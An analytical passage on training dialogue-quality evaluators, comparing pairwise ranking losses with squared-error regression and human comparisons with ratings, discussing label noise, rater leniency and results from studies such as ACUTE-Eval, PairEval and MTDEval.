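RankNet's loss suits search engines less well because the top of the list matters more in search. The usual measure of search quality, NDCG, gives the highest-ranked results the most weight, but it is hard to train on directly because it changes only when two documents swap places. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) solved this with LambdaRank, which multiplies each pair's gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two documents would cause. Other measures can replace NDCG, such as the rank correlation that *LambdaRankIC* (2026) uses for financial prediction. CMADE uses only the computational shortcut and leaves out the NDCG weighting, which suits a test that counts every pair equally.

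### Ties and near-ties

The pairwise model skips the 28% of pairs that are tied, and in 70% of these both dialogues are rated 5. A regressor is trained to predict 5 for both, even if one went well and the other failed but the user rated it politely. The pairwise loss doesn't penalize the model for scoring them differently.

Dropping ties also changes how much each rating counts. Each dialogue rated 1 appears in 3,222 untied pairs, but each dialogue rated 5 appears in only 2,020. As a result, dialogues rated 5 fill 34% of the places in the training pairs, although they are 44% of the dialogues.

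It's unclear how much this helped. Burges and colleagues trained on artificial data both with ties, given a target probability of 0.5, and without them. With 1,000 training items, accuracy was 68.2% with ties and 68.1% without. But a formula had produced those labels, so tied items were similar. Gunrock dialogues rated 5 often weren't similar to each other, so treating them as equal could do more harm.

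The untied pairs have plenty of errors too. The table combines the experts' disagreement rates with the number of pairs at each gap:

| Gap between ratings | Pairs | Share of untied pairs | Label contradicts the experts | Log-odds that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,814,864 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1,385,540 | 29.4% | 38.3% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 897,856 | 19.1% | 22.0% | 1.27 |
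| 4 | 612,968 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 1.68 |

Overall, about 35% of the pair labels contradict the experts. Some developers drop near-ties to reduce such errors. *URGENT-PK* (2025), a model that compares speech recordings, ignores training pairs whose average ratings differ by 0.3 or less. On Gunrock's data, keeping only pairs whose ratings differ by at least two points would cut the share of wrong labels to about 28% and leave 61% of the untied pairs. Requiring a difference of at least three points would cut it to 19%, but would also remove every dialogue rated 3, because no rating is more than two points from 3.

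A less drastic option is to keep every pair and account for the chance that its label is wrong. *DrEM* (2026), a method for ranking videos, estimates the probability that each label is flipped, which is lower when the margin is large. It then mixes the loss for the labeled winner with the loss for the opposite label.

### How a model can beat its labels

The plain pairwise model disagreed with the experts on 27% of the test pairs, although about 35% of its training labels were wrong by the experts' standard. Its advantage over the raw user ratings may be larger than these figures suggest. Liang and colleagues don't report how many test pairs had equal user ratings. If 28% did, choosing by user rating and flipping a coin for ties would have been wrong about 39% of the time.

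Suppose dialogues of kind X are better than those of kind Y, but each label comparing them has a 35% chance of being wrong. The average loss is lowest when the model gives X a 65% chance of winning, which means a score difference of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The noise makes the difference smaller, but the model still scores X higher every time. With 25 independent labels, a majority vote would pick X about 94% of the time.

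This only works if the model can recognise which dialogues are alike and the errors aren't biased in one direction. If users consistently didn't penalise a fault that the experts disliked, training on more of their ratings would only make the model learn not to penalise it either.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested learning at almost the same noise level. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons with the pairwise logistic loss. In one version, they randomly flipped 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs. They then used each small model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The large model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of that number's logarithm. The noisy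 results followed this curve a little less closely, and the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

However, averaging out noise can't by itself explain why the pairwise model beat the regressor, since a regressor also averages over similar dialogues. The pairwise loss also gives only a weak reward for telling dialogues apart. If 35% of labels are wrong at random, even a model that knew every true winner could lower its average loss only from 0.693 to about 0.647.

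### Leniency and the number of pairs

Subtracting one rating from another removes the rater's leniency only if the same person gave both ratings. People often argue for pairwise training on the grounds that it removes leniency in this way. Suppose a rating is the dialogue's quality plus the rater's leniency plus other noise, and that leniency and other noise each have a variance of 1. The difference between two ratings then has a noise variance of 2 if one person gave both. With two raters the noise variance is 4, because the difference also includes the gap between their leniencies.

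Gunrock's ratings came from thousands of customers, so different people had rated the two dialogues in almost every training pair. Differences in leniency therefore did not cancel, and the pairwise model, like the regressor, could only average them out over many dialogues. In Sun and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons, by contrast, one annotator judges both responses, so any harshness that applies equally to both cancels. Another remedy is to estimate each rater's bias, as the speech-quality models described in *Unifying Listener Scoring Scales* (2025) do, but this requires several ratings from each person.

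Turning 3,608 ratings into millions of pairs doesn't add information, because every pair is derived from the ratings. Anyone who saw all the verdicts, including ties, could sort the dialogues back into the same five groups. The errors in the pairs are also far from independent, since one careless rating of 1 can put the wrong label on thousands of them.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study how to find the best design, such as a protein, using only past measurements. They prove a bound on the error of a model trained to rank. The bound's allowance for a finite sample includes the term 3√(log(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of measured items rather than pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With m = 3,608 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.061. It would be 0.002 if the 4.7 million untied pairs counted as independent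 observations.

### Is the size of a rating gap just noise?

RankNet with yes-or-no labels treats a 5 against a 1 the same as a 5 against a 4. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that ignoring the size of the gap can improve a ranking. In its model, people compare items and say how strongly they prefer one. The better item is more likely to win, but the stated strength doesn't depend on how much better it is. Adding up the strengths instead of counting wins therefore only adds noise, and with enough data, counting wins gives a more accurate ranking. If strengths were distributed like the gaps in the table above, adding them up would take about 26% more comparisons than counting wins to separate two nearly equal items as reliably.

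They also tested this on real movie ratings, using the difference between two ratings by the same user as a comparison. For each pair of popular movies, they used 70% of the comparisons to decide which movie was better and checked that decision against the rest. Counting wins predicted the remaining comparisons better than adding up the differences. The improvement was highly statistically significant, but with so many movie pairs, even a small improvement would be.

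Gunrock's ratings don't fit the assumption behind the proof. A label from a four-point gap was right 84% of the time, compared with only 55% for a one-point gap. The best weight for an independent vote is its log-odds of being right, and the last column of the table shows that these log-odds rise at least in proportion to the gap. The figure for the largest gap probably rests on only 40 or 50 pairs, but the trend is clear enough. The pairwise model did better on these dialogues even though discarding the gap size lost useful information. It could have kept some of that information, because RankNet also accepts probabilities as targets, such as 0.55 for a one-point gap and 0.84 for a four-point gap.

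### When squared error should win

A sufficiently accurate regressor must also rank well. To misorder two items whose true qualities differ by γ, it has to be wrong by at least γ/2 on one of them. Lyu and colleagues use this to show that

share of pairs in the wrong order ≤ (4/γ²) × (mean squared error on the better items + mean squared error on the worse items),

where γ is the smallest quality gap in the pairs and the errors are relative to true quality. If the gap is four points, a typical error of 0.45 on each item guarantees that at most 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order. If it is one point, the typical error has to be about 0.11. So squared error gives a useful guarantee when items differ a lot and a very weak one when they are close.

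Lyu and colleagues conclude that a ranking loss is better when gaps are small, provided the model gets most of its training pairs right. That condition is hard to meet when a third of the labels are wrong. Their argument also compares two upper bounds, and a regressor with a loose bound can still rank well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses a similar bound to support regression, arguing that accurate individual scores lead to accurate pairwise probabilities.

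Recent experiments in other fields are mixed:

- *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP for Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (2025) trained a model to judge medical scans. In preliminary experiments, a RankNet-style loss without ties beat squared error. The paper credits robustness to noisy ratings, which is plausible, but the better result alone doesn't show that noise was the reason.
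- Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, trained a model to predict which of two speech recordings sounds better. It improved only slightly on earlier models when the pair labels came from average ratings, and clearly on other data, including simulated pairs with little noise. This suggests that turning noisy ratings into pairs doesn't make them clean.
- *DenoiseRank* (2026) ranks search results with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Its developers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, and squared error came out best on some datasets. Diffusion models normally train with squared error, so this may not carry over to a model like BERT.

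None of these experiments isolates the effect of noise. Doing so would require training the same model on the same items several times using each loss, with increasing amounts of noise added to the ratings.

In principle, squared error has an advantage over a pairwise loss when scores have little noise and few extreme errors, and when the steps on the scale are meaningful. An average over many raters meets these conditions better than a single user's rating on a five-point scale, and a count of completed tasks meets them better still. In such cases, the size of the difference between two scores is informative, but a pairwise loss with yes-or-no labels discards it.

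Squared error is also the natural choice when a developer needs magnitudes. A regressor's average output over a week of dialogues estimates their average rating, but a RankNet-style model's average score does not. A developer mainly concerned with failures also may not want the divisive kind of dialogue to rank first, since 40% of its users gave it a 1.

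## When is a human comparison worth more than a rating?

A developer can change the label as well as the loss, by asking people to compare dialogues instead of rating them. Liang and colleagues make the usual argument that rating requires a person to keep the same standard across dialogues, whereas comparing involves only the two at hand. Their two experts had a high kappa when comparing dialogues, but there is no comparable figure for two experts rating the same dialogues.

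A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values. Comparisons are therefore worth collecting only if they are less noisy or cheaper than ratings.

### Seven tasks done both ways

Shah, Parekh and colleagues measured the noise directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to one of two versions. In one, workers entered a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the item with the larger number.

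To measure both versions the same way, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items was rated higher. They counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no true answers, so for these two tasks "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other.

A year later, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reported the same seven tasks with some different figures, which are presumably corrections:

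| Task | Error when comparing, 2014 | Error of converted ratings, 2014 | Error when comparing, 2015 | Error of converted ratings, 2015 | Median time, comparing and rating (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% | 84 s, 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% | 316 s, 525 s |
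| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

The most dramatic result in the 2014 paper, for city distances, almost disappears in the later figures, and ratings do slightly better than comparisons on taglines. Comparisons still gave fewer errors on the other six tasks, and the difference was large for circles and piano notes. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For ages, ten photographs give at most nine consecutive pairs per worker, or about 450 per version, and even with that many judgements the four-point gap is less than two standard errors.

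Workers also finished the comparison version of every task faster, by roughly a quarter to a half. These times are for a whole task, though, and don't show how long a single judgement took.

Such results are consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. According to the theorem, processing data can't add information about the thing you want to know. A comparison worked out from two ratings therefore can't contain more information than the ratings, and it usually contains less because the ratings can't be recovered from it. But a person who compares two responses directly isn't working from those ratings, so the theorem doesn't limit that comparison to the information in them.

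This is true of comparisons computed from ratings, such as the pairs that CMADE trains on, but not necessarily of comparisons that people make directly, which are separate observations with their own noise. If workers compared two circles by estimating each area and subtracting, their errors should have been about the same in both versions, but they were 6% and 17%. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way.

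### Noise decides, at any sample size

Lower noise in single judgements doesn't settle which method gives better estimates, because each comparison still carries less detail. To study this, Shah and colleagues use two simple models. Let w(i) be the true quality of item i:

rating of i = w(i) + noise with standard deviation r,

verdict on i and j = the sign of [w(i) − w(j) + noise with standard deviation c].

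The second is the Thurstone model. Its noise c applies to the judgement of the pair as a whole. Suppose there are d items and n judgements, spread evenly over the items or over all possible pairs. If n is large enough, the average squared error per item, for the best possible estimator in the worst case, is

ratings: r² × d/n,

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × c² × d/n and (5/κ²) × c² × d/n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/c) × (1 − Φ(2B/c)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average.

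For example, with 10 items, 1,000 ratings and r = 1, each item gets 100 ratings and the average squared error is 0.01. Doubling the number of judgements halves the error for ratings and both error bounds for comparisons. So if one method is better because it has less noise, collecting more data won't reverse that advantage. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a small sample with known answers before choosing.

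The theorem's bounds are too loose to give a usable threshold. With B and c both equal to 1, κ is about 0.022 and the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. In 2015, Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work.

They also tried both methods on three of the tasks. They drew five workers from each version 100 times, estimated every item's value from the answers each time, and averaged the results. In the 2014 paper, they rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which helps comparisons because they have no absolute scale.

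| | Spelling | Distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, ratings | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Kendall's tau, comparisons | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Kendall's tau, ratings | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

Ratings gave slightly lower squared error on the spelling task, where the two methods were about equally noisy. Comparisons gave lower squared error on the other two tasks and ordered the items more accurately in all three.

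However, the result for distances is suspicious. A tau of 0.085 means the ratings ordered the cities' distances hardly better than chance. That fits the 46% error rate from 2014, which would give a tau of about 0.08. An error rate of 20% would give about 0.6 for a single worker, and averaging five workers should normally raise it. The 2015 paper changed the error rate but repeated these estimates unchanged, so they may still have whatever problem the new error rate corrected.

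### How noisy can a comparison be?

For two items of nearly equal quality, a threshold is easy to calculate from the same models. It depends on Fisher information, which measures how much one judgement narrows down an unknown quantity. With many judgements, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total information.

Let D be the true difference in quality between A and B. A wins a comparison with probability Φ(D/c), so one comparison carries this much information about D:

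φ(D/c)² / [c² × Φ(D/c) × (1 − Φ(D/c))],

where φ is the normal density. When D is close to 0, φ² is 1/(2π) and Φ × (1 − Φ) is 1/4, so the information is 2/(πc²), or about 0.64/c². One rating of each item gives an estimate of D with variance 2r², so the two ratings together carry 1/(2r²).

One comparison therefore beats the two ratings if

2/(πc²) > 1/(2r²), which means c < 1.13r.

If every judgement costs the same, the developer can buy two comparisons instead of the two ratings, and the threshold rises to c < 1.60r.

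If a person compares two items by silently rating both and subtracting, then c is √2 × r, or 1.41r, and the comparison is worth only 64% of the two ratings. The data processing inequality leads us to expect such a loss. Comparisons would still be the better choice if each took no longer than a single rating. This is unlikely for long dialogues, because reading takes most of the time and a comparison requires reading two, so the 1.13 threshold is more relevant for them.

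Leniency can determine whether a comparison is worth more than two ratings. In the earlier example, leniency and other noise each had a variance of 1. If different people rate the two items, r² is 2. If one person compares them, leniency cancels and c² is also 2, so c equals r and the comparison is worth more. But if the developer can remove leniency from the ratings, r² falls to 1, c is 1.41r and the ratings are worth more.

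These thresholds favour comparisons too much when there are many items, because rating one item helps to rank it against all the others. For many items of nearly equal quality, with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13r if all judgements cost the same and about 0.80r if a comparison costs as much as two ratings.

Comparisons also become less informative when the items are far apart in quality. If the true difference is 2c, a comparison provides about 0.13/c² of information, a fifth as much as for equal items. Nearly everyone picks the same winner, so the choices reveal little about how much better it is. This matters less to a developer who only needs the order of the items.

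### The case for ratings

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, corrected people's ratings of chatbots for how harsh or lenient each person was. Each worker talked to six chatbots and, after each conversation, rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun. The researchers then subtracted each worker's mean from each of their scores and divided the result by that worker's standard deviation.

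One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad, giving random replies with some words replaced. If a worker's scores for it weren't significantly lower than for the others, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. This removed 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The ten chatbots' final scores had a correlation of 0.969 between the two runs.

That very good agreement is about each chatbot's average quality over many conversations. Ji and colleagues stress that their method doesn't depend on individual ratings being consistent. But a learned evaluator usually trains on labels for individual dialogues, where noise hasn't averaged out.

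*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) reports that the main machine translation competition ranked systems by relative judgements until 2016, when organisers tried ratings from 0 to 100 and found that these ranked the systems in much the same way. It also cites a 2007 study in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert ratings (a few fixed steps, such as 1 to 5) than when they ranked outputs.

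The type of rating scale may matter. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) compared four ways of collecting judgements of dialogue and found that Likert scales gave the least consistent results, while continuous scales gave more consistent ones. An experiment that compares pairwise judgements only with a five-point scale may make ratings in general look worse than they are.

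Contrary to a common assumption, raters' scores can be useful for more than their order even when nobody knows how the raters' scales differ, as Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives better items higher scores but may otherwise use the scale in any way. Because neither reviewer has seen both items, a method that uses only their rankings can do no better than guess.

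Picking the item with the higher score may be no better. If one reviewer always scores higher than the other, this just picks whichever item the lenient reviewer got. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can guarantee better than 50% accuracy. A rule with some randomness can. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + g/(1 + g)) / 2,

where g is the gap between the two scores.

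Suppose A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.4. The strict reviewer reports the true value, and the lenient one adds 1.

| Assignment | Scores | Gap | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer gets A | A 0.9, B 1.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Lenient reviewer gets A | A 1.9, B 0.4 | 1.5 | 80% |

The average is 57%. The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better item, and it gives larger gaps more weight. Wang and Shah also extend it to many reviewers and to rankings of many items, where each reviewer scores a pair. If the true order is random, their method beats every method that uses only the rankings.

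The guarantee is weak, and using the rule can reduce accuracy. In a simulation where one of the two reviewers always added 1, the rule was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers reported true values, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. A developer who has reason to think raters differ in a simple way will probably do better by estimating their leniency, as Ji and colleagues did.

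Wang and Shah also assume that a person's scores and rankings agree. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in quick crowd tasks, where comparisons are often easier and faster to make. Their proof shows that ratings contain useful information beyond the order, but not that asking for ratings is better than asking for comparisons.

### Comparing whole conversations

Li, Weston and Roller (2019) developed ACUTE-Eval, the best-known comparison method for dialogue, at Facebook. An annotator sees two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and another speaker, and picks the better chatbot. Earlier pairwise tests usually compared single replies, so they couldn't reveal faults such as a chatbot repeating itself.

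Li and colleagues objected to rating whole conversations from 1 to 5 because annotators differ in how harshly they score and how much of the scale they use. The first chatbot annotators see also influences their later ratings, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Comparisons can reuse old conversations, so researchers can test a new chatbot against one from an earlier paper without anyone talking to the old one again. Researchers can also easily catch careless annotators by including a pair with an obvious winner.

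The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues tried 13 questions, each with about 20 annotators. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of annotators gave the most common answer. When they asked annotators to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one was boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7% did. But that difference amounts to only three or four people. All the questions about one task also used the same hand-picked pair of conversations, in which the chatbot was visibly worse than the human, so the best wording may be different for a closer pair.

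*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the chatbot BlenderBot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation. For some intermediate design choices, annotators compared "self-chats", in which a chatbot plays both speakers, because conversations with people were too expensive to collect.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, then tested whether comparisons really are better at telling chatbots apart. They used five methods:

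- Workers chat with a bot and judge each reply as they go.
- The same workers rate the bot from 1 to 5 at the end.
- Workers chat with two bots at once, choosing between their replies at every turn.
- Workers read two finished conversations between people and bots and choose the better bot, as in ACUTE-Eval.
- Workers do the same with self-chats.

Smith and colleagues compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three variants. One could give shorter replies, one was much smaller (90 million parameters), and one was trained on Reddit but not on purpose-built dialogue data. They expected the full BlenderBot to be better each time, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. To get win rates from the two rating methods, they repeatedly drew ratings for both bots and checked which was higher.

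Workers judged which bot they preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. Averaged over these three questions, the full BlenderBot's win rates were:

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each reply | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Rate the whole conversation | 61% | 63% | 71% |
| Choose a reply at every turn | 79% | 53% | 90% |
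| Choose between conversations | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| Choose between self-chats | 79% | 56% | 64% |

No method won every time. Rating whole conversations did better than choosing between them in two of the three cases, but much worse in the third. The four-point difference for the smaller model means little, because each bot got only about 68 ratings, which gives its win rate a standard error of four or five points. The ten-point difference for the Reddit-only model is more suggestive.

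The workers who rated whole conversations had taken part in them, while those who chose between conversations read other people's. Smith and colleagues suspect that nonsensical replies are more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation. This could help explain the 90% for choosing at every turn, but it can't be the whole explanation, because workers who judged single replies had also taken part, and their judgements gave only 62%.

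Comparisons have a large advantage in the first column because the two bots differed only in the length of their replies, which is much easier to see when the replies are side by side. Many workers who chose the longer replies described them as "detailed" or "longer". If users really prefer long replies, the comparisons were more sensitive. But long replies may just look more impressive next to short ones, in which case the comparisons exaggerated a difference that matters less to someone talking to a single bot.

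Comparisons also take longer than ratings. Choosing between conversations took about 6 hours for one pair of bots and one question, or about 18 hours for all three questions. Collecting both kinds of ratings on all three questions took 4.4 hours per bot, or about 9 hours for two bots. The difference grows with the number of bots. Rating all four took less than 18 hours, whereas comparing all six possible pairs on three questions would take over 100 hours.

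But the ratings also changed noticeably from day to day, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings for all four bots at the same time to make them comparable, so a developer who later adds a fifth bot loses part of the saving. When they split the data into blocks of equal working time, the win rates from whole-conversation ratings varied more than those from the other methods they checked.

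### The same experts rating and comparing

None of these dialogue studies had the same people rate and compare the same conversations. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories, judged 50 paintings per category on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per category, with ties allowed. While rating, they could look at reference paintings for each level of the scale, so the study gave rating a fair test.

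| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W between the experts' rankings (1 is perfect agreement) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts gave the same verdict on a pair | 42.4% | 28.7% |

To calculate Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. This makes it a fairer test than Kendall's W. For W, a painting's place in an expert's ranking depended on about 24 comparisons but only one rating, so a careless comparison did much less harm than a careless rating. The advantage of comparisons is smaller in kappa than in W, but it appeared in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Some of it may come from the coarse five-point scale, which can't separate paintings that an expert considers slightly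 different.

The comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours in total against 7 for the ratings. A single comparison took roughly as long as a single rating, but there were over 12 times as many comparisons. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the corresponding correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half, while one expert's comparisons took about seven hours. Each method was checked against its own five-expert ranking, so these correlations don't show which method came closer to the paintings' true quality. Still, with a fixed budget, hiring more experts to rate may well have been the better choice.

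Zhao and colleagues also needed the ratings to put the comparisons on a scale. They used two statistical methods to convert the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. They anchored the scores with paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, using at most six for each category and quality. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with these anchors and 0.28 without them.

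## Do other trained dialogue evaluators show the same advantage?

Several other pairwise evaluators have agreed with people better than pointwise ones, but in most of these experiments the two kinds also differed in pretraining or training data. A 2024 study came closest to a fair test by training the same language model to judge replies both ways. The pairwise version had a much higher Pearson correlation with human ratings than the pointwise version, but almost the same Spearman correlation.

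### An early pair classifier

Zhou and Xu tested their BERT pair classifier on machine-generated replies to everyday conversations. Twenty graduate students rated the replies from 1 to 5. Zhou and Xu didn't use human comparisons for the test, partly because they thought comparisons would favour their own model.

| Evaluator | Spearman, single replies | Spearman, whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier | 0.473 | 0.764 |
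| ADEM | 0.353 | 0.541 |
| Real-or-generated classifier | 0.197 | 0.491 |
| BLEU | 0.053 | 0.217 |

The real-or-generated classifier is also a BERT model, but it takes one reply at a time and estimates the probability that a person wrote it.

The pair classifier's lead of 0.22 over ADEM in correlation for whole systems could also come from BERT's pretraining and from how Zhou and Xu calculated the systems' scores. ADEM doesn't use BERT, and without BERT's pretraining the pair classifier's correlation fell by about 0.12, to 0.644. For ADEM, Zhou and Xu averaged the scores of a system's replies, but for the pair classifier they used skill ratings from matches between systems. When they averaged the pair classifier's scores for single replies instead, its correlation fell by about 0.11, to 0.651. If the two effects simply add up, they account for the whole lead.

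The pair classifier also had far more training data, because most of its pairs need no human labels. ADEM apparently had only the annotators' judgements of 40 extra samples, compared with 4,104 rated replies in the original study. Needing fewer human labels is arguably a benefit of the pairwise form, since it's reasonable to assume that a human reply is usually better than a machine's, but there is no equally simple way to rate each reply. Without any human labels, the pair classifier still had a correlation of 0.602.

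Zhou and Xu report that removing comparison lowers the system-level correlation from 0.764 to 0.491. But the version without comparison is the real-or-generated classifier, which also lacks the human labels and the pairs from earlier and later stages of a system's training. It learns to put all machine replies in one class and is then tested on ranking them. A pointwise model trained on ratings might have done much better.

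Removing the tie option lowered the correlation to 0.557. Ties made almost no difference in the RankNet experiment on artificial data, but they matter more here. Zhou and Xu label two replies from the same source as indistinguishable, so about half of the pairs they make from human and machine writing are ties.

They also found that annotators agreed more when comparing (a kappa of 0.76) than when rating (0.53), though each figure comes from only 20 samples. The annotators compared each sample with four others, and its score from 1 to 5 depended on how many it beat. Unlike a rating, this score combines four judgements rather than one. If we treat kappa as a measure of reliability, averaging four independent ratings would raise it from 0.53 to about 0.82. The difference therefore doesn't show that a single comparison is more reliable than a single rating.

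### The same model trained both ways

*PairEval* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) kept the model and the training data the same. Its evaluator, also called PairEval, is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It takes two conversations, one ending with the reply under evaluation and the other drawn at random from a collection of human conversations, and outputs the probability that the first conversation's final reply is better. PairEval does this with three such reference conversations, each in both orders, and averages the six probabilities. Because it compares every reply with the same references, the average works as an absolute score.

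Park and colleagues trained the evaluator on real replies paired with bad ones. Some of the bad replies came from other conversations, and people wrote the rest to look relevant but not fit the conversation.

The pointwise version, DirectEval, learned from the same examples. It reads one conversation and answers whether the final reply is good, and its score is the probability of "yes". The table shows both versions' correlations with human ratings on six test sets:

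| Test set | Pearson, pointwise | Pearson, pairwise | Spearman, pointwise | Spearman, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog-GRADE | 0.386 | 0.478 | 0.451 | 0.558 |
| DailyDialog-Zhao | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| ConvAI2-GRADE | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.562 | 0.566 |
| ConvAI2-USR | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.711 |
| TopicalChat-USR | 0.398 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| FED | 0.444 | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
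| Average | 0.498 | 0.585 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

The pairwise version's small lead in Spearman correlation comes entirely from DailyDialog-GRADE, which has 300 replies. On the other five sets, the pointwise version averages slightly higher, at 0.651 against 0.645. Even on DailyDialog-GRADE, the training examples mattered more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise. When Park and colleagues trained PairEval on random replies instead of deliberately misleading ones, its Spearman correlation on that set fell from 0.564 to 0.396 (with one reference conversation instead of three).

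The difference in Pearson correlation is much larger, especially on TopicalChat-USR, where the two versions rank replies about equally well. DirectEval's scores seem to bunch up near 1. It gave 0.99 to one TopicalChat reply that people had rated 3.0, but that reply was 78% of the way down its ranking, so roughly three-quarters of the replies must have scored about 0.99 or higher. This bunching lowers the Pearson correlation but doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Converting the scores from probabilities to log-odds would spread them out and might remove much of the gap, but Park and colleagues don't report trying this.

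Averaging over several references also spreads out PairEval's scores. Using three references instead of one raised its average Pearson correlation from 0.533 to 0.585, but its Spearman correlation only from 0.629 to 0.631. The two extra references therefore account for more than half of its Pearson lead over DirectEval.

Comparison helped more when the test consisted of pairs. Park and colleagues paired human replies with corrupted copies and checked whether the evaluators preferred the originals. PairEval read the two versions together, while DirectEval scored them separately. Over ten kinds of corruption, PairEval was right 96.2% of the time and DirectEval 88.2%. The difference was largest for repetition (98.4% against 71.9%), though DirectEval was slightly better on two kinds. Reading both versions together probably makes it easier to notice what has changed. This could also help a developer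 choose between two replies to the same message, although real alternatives usually differ in more than one way.

### Scores learned from five judges

MTDEval learns from comparisons but scores dialogues one at a time. Tang and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, each pair with the same user messages but different chatbot replies. Five LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each picked the better dialogue or called the pair a tie.

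MTDEval uses the Thurstone model to turn the difference between two dialogues' scores into P(B beats A), the chance that dialogue B is better than dialogue A. It also estimates two numbers for each judge: the chance of picking B when B really is better, and the chance of picking A when A is. Training maximises the probability of the judges' verdicts,

P(verdicts) = P(B beats A) × P(verdicts if B is better) + P(A beats B) × P(verdicts if A is better),

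and ignores verdicts of "even".

Suppose one judge who is right 90% of the time picks B, and two judges who are each right 60% of the time pick A. The probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is better. Training therefore raises B's score relative to A's, even though most judges picked A.

The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If several of them like the same superficial style, their agreement will count as evidence of quality, and the model will overestimate their reliability.

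The table compares MTDEval with GPT-4o and with the reward model ArmoRM. MTDEval's base comes from ArmoRM, and Tang and colleagues kept it frozen, training only a small scoring network on top.

| Benchmark | Measure | MTDEval | ArmoRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDial-IEval, ratings | Spearman | 0.617 | 0.547 | 0.641 |
| MT-Bench, ratings | Spearman | 0.554 | 0.427 | 0.707 |
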